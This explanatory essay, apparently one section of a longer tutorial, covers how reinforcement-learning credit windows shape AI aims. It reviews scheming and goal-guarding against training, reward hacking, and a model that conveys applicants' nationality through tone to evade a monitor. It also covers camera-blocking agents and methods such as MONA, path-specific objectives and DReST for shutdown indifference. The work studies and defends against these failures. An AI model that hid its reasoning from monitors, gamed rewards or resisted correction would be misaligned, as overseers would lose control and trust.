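In the cooperation game, p was 0.5 and the difference was −1, which gives the −0.25 found earlier. Only scores inside the window count, so an uncredited effect never enters the difference. What happens to the behaviour depends on what else it does:

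- **It lowers the score.** The teaser costs the wine chatbot 0.05, so it becomes rarer, whether or not it brings users back.
- **It leaves the score unchanged.** The average push is zero, and the behaviour stays about as common as it was before.
- **It raises the score for another reason.** If a flattering tone pleases users today and makes them dependent over the following months, training reinforces the tone, and the dependence comes with it.

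A developer who shows that dependence is uncredited has therefore not shown that it will be rare.

Even a behaviour that lowers the score can persist. The push against it shrinks as its probability p falls, because the model rarely produces the behaviour and so is rarely penalised for it. In this one-weight model, halving p from 1% to 0.5% takes about nine times as many updates as halving it from 10% to 5%. In a real model, updates to other behaviours can also raise or lower p through shared weights.

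The formula covers a model's behaviour but not its aims. Two aims that lead to the same behaviour throughout training receive the same scores, so the reward can't favour one over the other. Any claim about which aim the model ends up with is therefore a prediction.

### Why a model might stay indifferent

A model loses reward whenever it pursues an aim that extends beyond the episode at the expense of the task. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem but instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The letter gets no reward, even though it may be the better way to get the problem solved eventually.

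Developers can add to this pressure by offering the model a choice between some gold coins now and more coins after the episode, and training against the second option. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model has situational awareness, meaning before it understands that it is in training and how training works. After that, a model that wants coins over all time might take the coins now so that training doesn't change its goal.

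Training pushes hardest against longer-range aims when episodes affect one another, because the model then has more chances to give up reward now for reward later. A 2026 LessWrong post on reward-seeking AIs gives several examples. A model that cares about later rewards may lower its honesty score by leaving a trick out of its confession so that developers don't fix the flaw it exploited. If agents share a codebase and each earns reward for its own subtask, an agent that helps another loses time on its own work. An agent that tries to influence a future evaluator wastes steps, and a monitor may catch it.

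According to the post, current training mostly lacks such interactions, though they will probably become common. Isolating episodes stops a model from benefiting from later effects, but it also removes situations where training would penalise the model for caring about them.

A longer-range aim may also require extra reasoning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a model that pursues reward only as a means to a distant end, and so needs to check whether reward still serves that end. If training never uses this reasoning, it might atrophy, leaving a model that simply pursues reward. The update rule doesn't guarantee this, because a computation that never affects the output gets no gradient from the score. Something else would have to erode it, such as a penalty on large weights or updates that repurpose the same weights.

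If the reasoning does run, it may take little computation. In a passage quoted in *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, Carlsmith supposes that it takes ten of the 10,000 serial steps available for an input, or 0.1%. The essay argues that this extra computation probably doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It predicts, with 75% confidence, that if a model began training with a short passage of scheming in its reasoning, a similar amount of reinforcement learning wouldn't remove it, even with a mild length penalty. The essay also describes an experiment that could test this prediction.

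### Two sources of longer-range aims

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could come to care about what happens after the episode. The aim could arise for reasons unrelated to strategy, or training could produce it because it gives the model a strategic reason to perform well.

The argument for the first source is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model could naturally learn to want to solve a maths problem, and that goal need not include a five-minute limit. The model also may not measure time in minutes. It might learn to finish a task within 100 clicks, which doesn't determine whether it cares about the result a week later. Carlsmith thinks this difference in units makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it has a limit in calendar time.

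A longer-range aim could also develop when a model reflects on its jumble of habits and impulses and decides that it really wants coins over all time. Some humans have come to care about the distant future through reflection, although evolution never selected for effects that far away. Carlsmith is wary of this analogy because many reflective people still choose short-term goals, and capable AI systems may not need to reflect in this way.

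In his example of the second source, a model understands its training and is curious only about what it can learn in the current episode. This curiosity reduces its reward. Training could raise the reward by removing the curiosity, or by extending it so far into the future that the model decides to score well now in order to survive and learn more later.

The obstacle is that gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to improve the score. Making the curiosity last slightly longer may not lead to any strategic behaviour. Carlsmith compares this to taking a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family and looking for a tiny change to his brain that would make him devote himself to the distant future. He doesn't rule out the second source, because people are often wrong about what a long series of small improvements can produce, as they have been about the evolution of eyes.

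The first source requires much less of training. The longer-range aim only has to arise somehow and then score about as well as the alternatives, whereas the second source requires a continuous path of improvements leading to that aim.

### Whether longer episodes make a difference

The argument that a model loses reward by acting on effects past the end of the episode applies whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month. But Carlsmith expects long episodes to make longer-range aims somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks has more practice at predicting distant consequences and paying attention to them, and those habits could support a longer-range aim. He also suspects such a model would more readily drop the time limit on its aims, but says he can't justify this intuition.

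Training on short episodes doesn't ensure that a model's aims are short-term if the score depends on a forecast, as when a supervisor rewards decisions that look good for long-term profit. The supervisor may also be unable to distinguish a model that wants the company to do well from one that makes the same decisions because of a more dangerous long-term aim.

### The objection to "incentivized episode"

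Carlsmith's case for indifference starts from the claim that, "by definition", training doesn't directly pressure a model to have aims beyond the incentivized episode. The only commenter on Carlsmith's section about the two concepts of an episode argues that no definition can show this.

According to the commenter, a developer can know which events cause the updates, but not which aims those updates encourage, so "incentivizing episode" would be a better name. Suppose a developer could read a model's aims from its internal activity and rewarded every sign that it cared about the distant future. All the rewards would arrive within the episode, yet the run would train long-range concern as directly as possible, so it would be odd to say that this concern was, by definition, not under direct pressure.

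The commenter also argues that whether training favours an aim depends on how reliably the aim accompanies high scores. In the same way, keeping x small also keeps x² small, even if nobody adjusts x² directly. Good performance within an episode rarely requires a longer-range aim, but training pushes towards one whenever it is more common among high-scoring attempts.

The formula for the average push supports this. Suppose half of a coding agent's attempts show concern for future maintainers. These attempts earn an average reward of 0.7, because careful code passes more of the hidden tests, and the others earn an average of 0.6. The average push towards concern is then 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = +0.025, although the update doesn't depend on what happens to the maintainers.

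Carlsmith anticipates part of the objection. He accepts that a longer-range aim can sometimes earn more reward, perhaps because it is simpler and leaves more capacity for the task, and that it is then more natural to say training directly pressures the model towards that aim. He still calls the aim "beyond-episode" because the updates don't causally depend on consequences after the episode, but he admits that a precise definition is hard to give.

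The objection is correct that the definition doesn't imply an absence of pressure, but this doesn't undermine the scored window. The commenter claims that the only limit anyone can know by definition is the end of training, but a developer can often establish a shorter one from the code by changing a later reward and recomputing the update. Carlsmith's other argument also still holds, because an aim loses reward whenever it leads the model to neglect the task. The commenter accepts that the correction may matter little if it only changes "this can't happen" to "this is probably rare".

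We have to measure how rare a trait is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

### How likely each kind of reward-seeker is

The LessWrong post considers AIs that want reward for its own sake and asks whose reward they would want. An on-episode reward-seeker wants reward only for the current episode. A beyond-episode one wants it for a broader self, such as every copy of the model. It may also "goal-guard", which means giving up some of that broader reward during training so that training doesn't change its aim. The post gives these tentative credences for models in the near future:

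| Kind of reward-seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, and goal-guards | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, and doesn't goal-guard | 20% |

The figures divide up the reward-seekers, so they don't give the chance that a model will be one.

The broader aim may come first, because pretraining text tends to refer to an AI by its model name, as if all copies were one individual, and developers then train a consistent character into the model. By the time reinforcement learning teaches the model to want reward, "my reward" may already mean reward for every copy. The post cites weak evidence for this from a reward-hacking model that acted to protect reward hacking beyond its own episode.

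The post then gives three reasons why training might narrow the aim instead of teaching the model to guard it. The model may care about other episodes only in the near future, so it would have no reason to resist a change that takes effect later. The change may also be small, since the model would still want reward and only its idea of "self" would shrink. Finally, a beyond-episode reward-seeker is constantly tempted to act on its aim during training, because covering for another copy is easy and immediately gets it what it wants, whereas an AI that wanted paperclips would have nothing to gain during training and could wait.

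Other considerations favour goal-guarding. A model that guards its aim tries to pass the developers' tests, so developers choosing among finished models are more likely to pick it. Reward-seekers already think about how people oversee them, which is much of what goal-guarding requires. Because the two aims are similar, an on-episode reward-seeker may also drift towards the broader aim after release, for instance through notes that copies leave for one another.

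The post puts on-episode reward-seekers ahead mainly because it expects near-future models to be poor at goal-guarding, their sense of self to be malleable, and training to include some interaction between episodes. It also notes that Claude 4.6 Opus sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that the model partly identifies with a single instance. The post names three observations that would bear on the credences:

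- which sense of self is more salient after pretraining and character training
- whether training changes the aim or only the strategy when the two together score badly
- whether longer-range aims can spread by influencing future episodes

The numbers are judgements, not outputs of a model. The post argues that reinforcement learning favours on-episode aims, but it still gives beyond-episode aims a 45% probability. An argument from definitions might suggest instead that on-episode aims are nearly certain.

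*Thinking about reasoning models* estimates a chance of about 15% that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold will be schemers, down from the roughly 25% its author might have guessed in 2022. The main reason given is that pretraining on human text makes benign motives for hard work far more likely than scheming ones, and reinforcement learning adds too little information to move models far from that starting point. A commenter replies that a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 tried at great length to guess what would be rewarded.

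### What tests of trained models show

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models follow what they believe a grader rewards. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards one coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They measured reward-seeking by how much the two copies differed in the direction of the style each had been taught the grader rewards.

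This gap tended to grow over a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that had no safety training. For one coding style, the gap averaged 33 points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version trained to exploit its rewards. The effect may not be general, since *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3.

The measure can't separate the three kinds of reward-seeker in the table. Højmark and colleagues say it doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim.

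People also disagree about how far models pursue anything flexibly. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* contrasts "flexible reward-pursuit" with reflexes that reward has instilled. It argues that many of the bad habits people see in everyday use are reflexes, because they persist even when the user makes clear that they are unwelcome. A critic replies that the grader experiments show models adapting, and the author accepts that they do in some settings. If a habit is purely a reflex, the question of how far ahead the model cares has no answer, but the habit could still have lasting effects that training never credited.

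OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* provides more direct evidence. It reports that a model in reinforcement learning sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models. In some cases the model avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, or asked for its output to be excluded from training or given a negative reward. An ordinary update gives an action no credit for its effect on future models, and a model that wanted only reward on the current episode would have no reason to ask for less reward. These cases therefore suggest that a model can take account of effects beyond the episode without direct credit for them. They don't show that the model wants reward for its other copies, because a model that wanted its successors to behave well could make the same requests.

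## Choosing where credit stops

Designers can change which effects training credits by changing the update rule. The simplest change is to make the scored window longer or shorter. They can also keep the window the same and remove credit for effects that pass through one part of the world, or deliberately make a reward depend on earlier episodes.

### Short steps and a far-sighted overseer

MONA scores each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of its likely later usefulness. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which is Farquhar and colleagues' term for an undesired plan that earns a high reward and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. An example is the programming agent's edit at step 20 that weakens the final tests at step 400.

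At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …

while MONA favours the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

In code, the designer splits each attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs the usual policy-gradient update.

The reward at step 400 then has no effect on how training reinforces the edit at step 20. The edit is rewarded only according to the overseer's rating of it at the time. An overseer who sees no point in the edit will rate it below useful work, even without recognising it as the start of a trick. Penalising the trick directly would require someone to detect it first.

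### Three tests

Two of the tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, with the first step's reward serving as the approval. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the first step with the second step's reward.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. A language-model grader checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but had no instructions to check their coverage. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

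After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically repeated one trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting saved eight characters, which raised its reward by 0.016. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on hidden tests.

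In the second task, the model summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

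Ordinary training achieved a reward above 0.4 without triggering the monitor. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described an English applicant more doubtfully than a Welsh one with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's reward fell sharply. MONA's model achieved a reward of about 0.4, which did not change when the nationality did.

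The third task was a small grid world in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can first block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, which earns a reward of 2 instead of 1. Each move reduces the reward by 0.01. The approval for a move was the reward that an expert could expect from then on if the expert pushes in only one box. Blocking the camera doesn't help this expert, so the agent got no extra approval for doing it.

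Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the camera percentages below from results that the MONA team had released.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | Performance on hidden tests | Worse | Better |
| Loans | Average reward for decisions | Above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Loans | Monitor's penalty, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
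| Camera | Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Camera | Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% |

The test-writing result probably depends partly on the grader. Ten copies of a correct test are all correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would give MONA's model no reason to write varied tests. Filan raised this objection in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the MONA researchers. Lindner replied that the grader probably also slightly favored thorough tests, as a person would, and that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. The same grader didn't prevent the hack under ordinary training, though, so its preference was enough only once the second step's reward no longer worked against it.

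### Why approval must not depend on outcomes

Basing the approval on what actually happens next might seem more reliable than asking an overseer to guess. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen model, let it make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the tone swayed the frozen model's decision. Each update still covered only one step, but there was now a path from the summary to the reward:

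summary → frozen model's decision → approval

A very good forecaster can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market to estimate whether a summary will lead to a high reward. Traders may notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer then approves the hack without understanding it.

Approval is safest when it reflects whether an action would help the overseer finish the task personally. This is also the most restrictive option, since the overseer has to be able to complete the plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, an overseer could play out the whole task in the real environment and use the final reward, but this would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

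This advice conflicts with the finding that chatbots gave better shopping advice when the rater saw a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues argue that rating in hindsight helps with single-step hacks, such as flattery, but brings back multi-step ones. They would keep rating with foresight and address single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving raters better tools.

### Later results

In an updated version of the paper, Farquhar and colleagues report that they had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score in one loan experiment, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and conveyed it through tone instead. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, so it seldom tried the option that would have earned more reward. If so, a model can learn to hide its reasons even when it isn't penalized for stating them.

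The update also tests whether the loan hack needed two steps. It gives the model's summaries to a frozen decision-maker and measures how much of the reward disappears. With MONA, about half disappeared, because the summaries were neutral and the model had learned to make good decisions from them. With ordinary training, the drop was small at first and later grew to a similar size. The model's early summaries used a tone that would sway any reader, while its later ones used signals that the model itself had learned to read.

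In the camera world, the MONA paper applied MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the habit about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. MONA can therefore remove an existing hack as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

The approval in that world came from a perfect expert, which a real project wouldn't have. Heath replaced the expert with two classifiers. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to intended behaviour, the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best run produced no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour.

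That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to hack, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. The second classifier also needs examples that someone has labelled as hacking, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer can't recognise.

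### What MONA costs, and the replies

MONA can't reward a good action if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised more monitoring first.

If the approval equals the reward an expert could expect after taking over, the agent provably earns at least as much as the expert. Lindner told Filan that the gain could be large, because people can recognise good ideas that they wouldn't have had themselves, as he does when he reads research proposals. Filan pointed out that Lee Sedol took Move 37 seriously as soon as he saw it. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

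A longer window can partly make up for poor approval. In the camera world, agents with noisier approval needed training on more steps of future reward to solve the task, but with too many steps they began to hack. Lindner recalls a safe range of roughly 5 to 15 steps with noisy approval. The noise was random, and he expects systematic bias to be a bigger problem.

MONA also depends on what the overseer can foresee. An overseer who doesn't foresee that a plan will earn a high reward won't approve it for that reason, and one who also foresees that the plan will use bad means will reject it. Filan was worried about an overseer in between, who can tell that a plan will succeed but not that its means are bad. For instance, an agent might propose to set up a company that will meet a profit target, and the overseer might believe the company will meet it without being able to predict what the company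 will do.

Lindner agreed that approving such a plan makes the approval depend on the outcome again, and said the team had no general method for avoiding this. He thinks the case is uncommon, and that training is unlikely to find such plans because their first steps usually look odd to a person.

A single step can contain a whole harmful plan. In the programming task, the model could write, in one step, a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Lindner advises using the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For example, an overseer might review a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. When the researchers changed the camera world so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer windows remained safe. In a real task, however, the designer doesn't know the length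 of the shortest harmful plan. Approval also takes people's time, which Lindner thinks probably costs more than the shorter window saves in computing.

### Removing credit for one kind of effect

MONA stops credit at a point in time. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead removes credit for effects that pass through a protected part of the world. The paper calls such a part "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example.

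Let Z(a) be the state of the protected part after action a, and let ā be a default action. Let U(a, z) be the total reward if the agent takes action a while the protected part is in state z. Ordinary training scores an action by U(a, Z(a)). The path-specific objective scores it by

U(a, Z(ā))

which is the reward the action would have earned if the protected part had been as the default action would have left it. In a causal influence diagram, this crosses out the arrows that carry the agent's influence into Z.

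In the earlier recommender example, 50% of users clicked on political posts, but 40% would have clicked if they had held the opinions that apolitical posts would have left them with. Suppose apolitical posts are the default and 45% of users click on them.

| Posts | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 50% | 40% |
| Apolitical | 45% | 45% |

Ordinary training favours political posts because they change opinions in a way that brings more clicks. The path-specific objective doesn't count those extra clicks, so it favours apolitical posts.

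An agent with this objective can still respond to changes in the protected part. In one experiment, an agent had to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long route earned 1. The short route earned 10, but a person blocked it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person and earned 10. When the scoring held the person's position fixed, the short route earned nothing, so the agent took the long one. When the researchers made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the short route, earning 1.43 on average.

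The designer has to estimate Z(ā), a state that never occurred. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the protected part normally changes, or holding it at its current value. Experiments alone can't identify the effect over several steps, so an exact calculation needs a simulator or further assumptions. The estimate also must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive returns.

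An agent with no incentive to influence something can still change it by accident. Suppose 46% of users would click on political posts even if they held the opinions they would have had after seeing apolitical posts. Political posts would then score highest under the path-specific objective too, and would shift opinions as much as before. The method is safe only if the protected part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but can survive being used as a mallet.

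Their main experiment used the simulated news recommender from the research on hidden incentives. Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But interests still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations. Showing that a system is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which can be done with a single harmful example.

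### Making a reward depend on earlier episodes

Sometimes a designer wants one episode to affect the reward in the next. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) describes training agents to have no preference about how long they run, so that they don't resist shutdown. The agents collect coins in small grid worlds, each with a button that delays the end of the run. An ordinary reward would favour pressing the button whenever the extra time lets the agent collect more coins.

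Their rule, called DReST, groups many runs, or "mini-episodes", into a "meta-episode", which is closer to what textbooks call an episode. In mini-episode i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length in the meta-episode, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most coin value it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage that long runs get from having more coins within reach. The factor with λ (set to 0.9) reduces the reward for a length that the agent has already chosen more than its share of times.

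Suppose there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short one three times and the long one once. In the fifth mini-episode, the factor is 0.9^(3 − 2) = 0.9 for a short run and 0.9^(1 − 2) = 1.11 for a long one. Over 64 mini-episodes, an agent that collected every coin it could would earn about 19 if it always chose the short run, and about 67 on average if it chose the length at random.

Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this rule chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length. They trained agents in nine grid worlds, with 64 mini-episodes in each of 2,048 meta-episodes. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to vary the length at random, and they didn't need many more mini-episodes than agents with an ordinary reward. These agents were very simple, and the claim that a capable agent trained this way would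 accept shutdown rests on a theoretical argument.

The proof assumes that the agent can't tell one mini-episode from another. An agent that could count them could choose 32 short runs followed by 32 long ones and earn about 102. It would then have a definite preference at every point, which the rule is supposed to prevent. A notes file that carried over between mini-episodes could be enough to let the agent count them.

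### The options compared

| Goal | Where to stop credit | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that gains nothing from making users return | At the reply's own score | Clarifying questions and slow teaching earn nothing for their later benefits. | The company picks releases by how many users return. |
| A chatbot that asks useful questions | One or more turns later, with a user who can respond | Training needs realistic users and has noisier scores. | The chatbot steers users towards messages that are easy to answer. |
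| An agent that completes a long task with a result that is easy to check | At the final score | Training needs many attempts. | An early step tampers with the final check. |
| An agent whose work is hard to check | After each step, with approval for its expected usefulness (MONA) | Overseers spend time on approval, and good plans they don't understand earn nothing extra. | One step contains the whole harmful plan, or the approval depends on outcomes. |
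| An agent that leaves a codebase in good order | After the next tasks, or at the end of the task with a value estimate added | Later scores add noise, and a value estimate needs data on what follows. | The estimate is wrong, or the agent makes later tasks look easier than they are. |
| A recommender that doesn't exploit users' opinions | Where an effect passes through those opinions (path-specific objective) | The designer has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. | Opinions change as a side effect, or the estimate depends on the agent's actions. |
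| An agent with no preference about when it shuts down | At the end of a series of runs, with less reward for lengths it has overused (DReST) | Training needs many matching runs, and the agent gives up the extra coins it could get by always running longer. | The agent can tell the runs apart and plans across them. |
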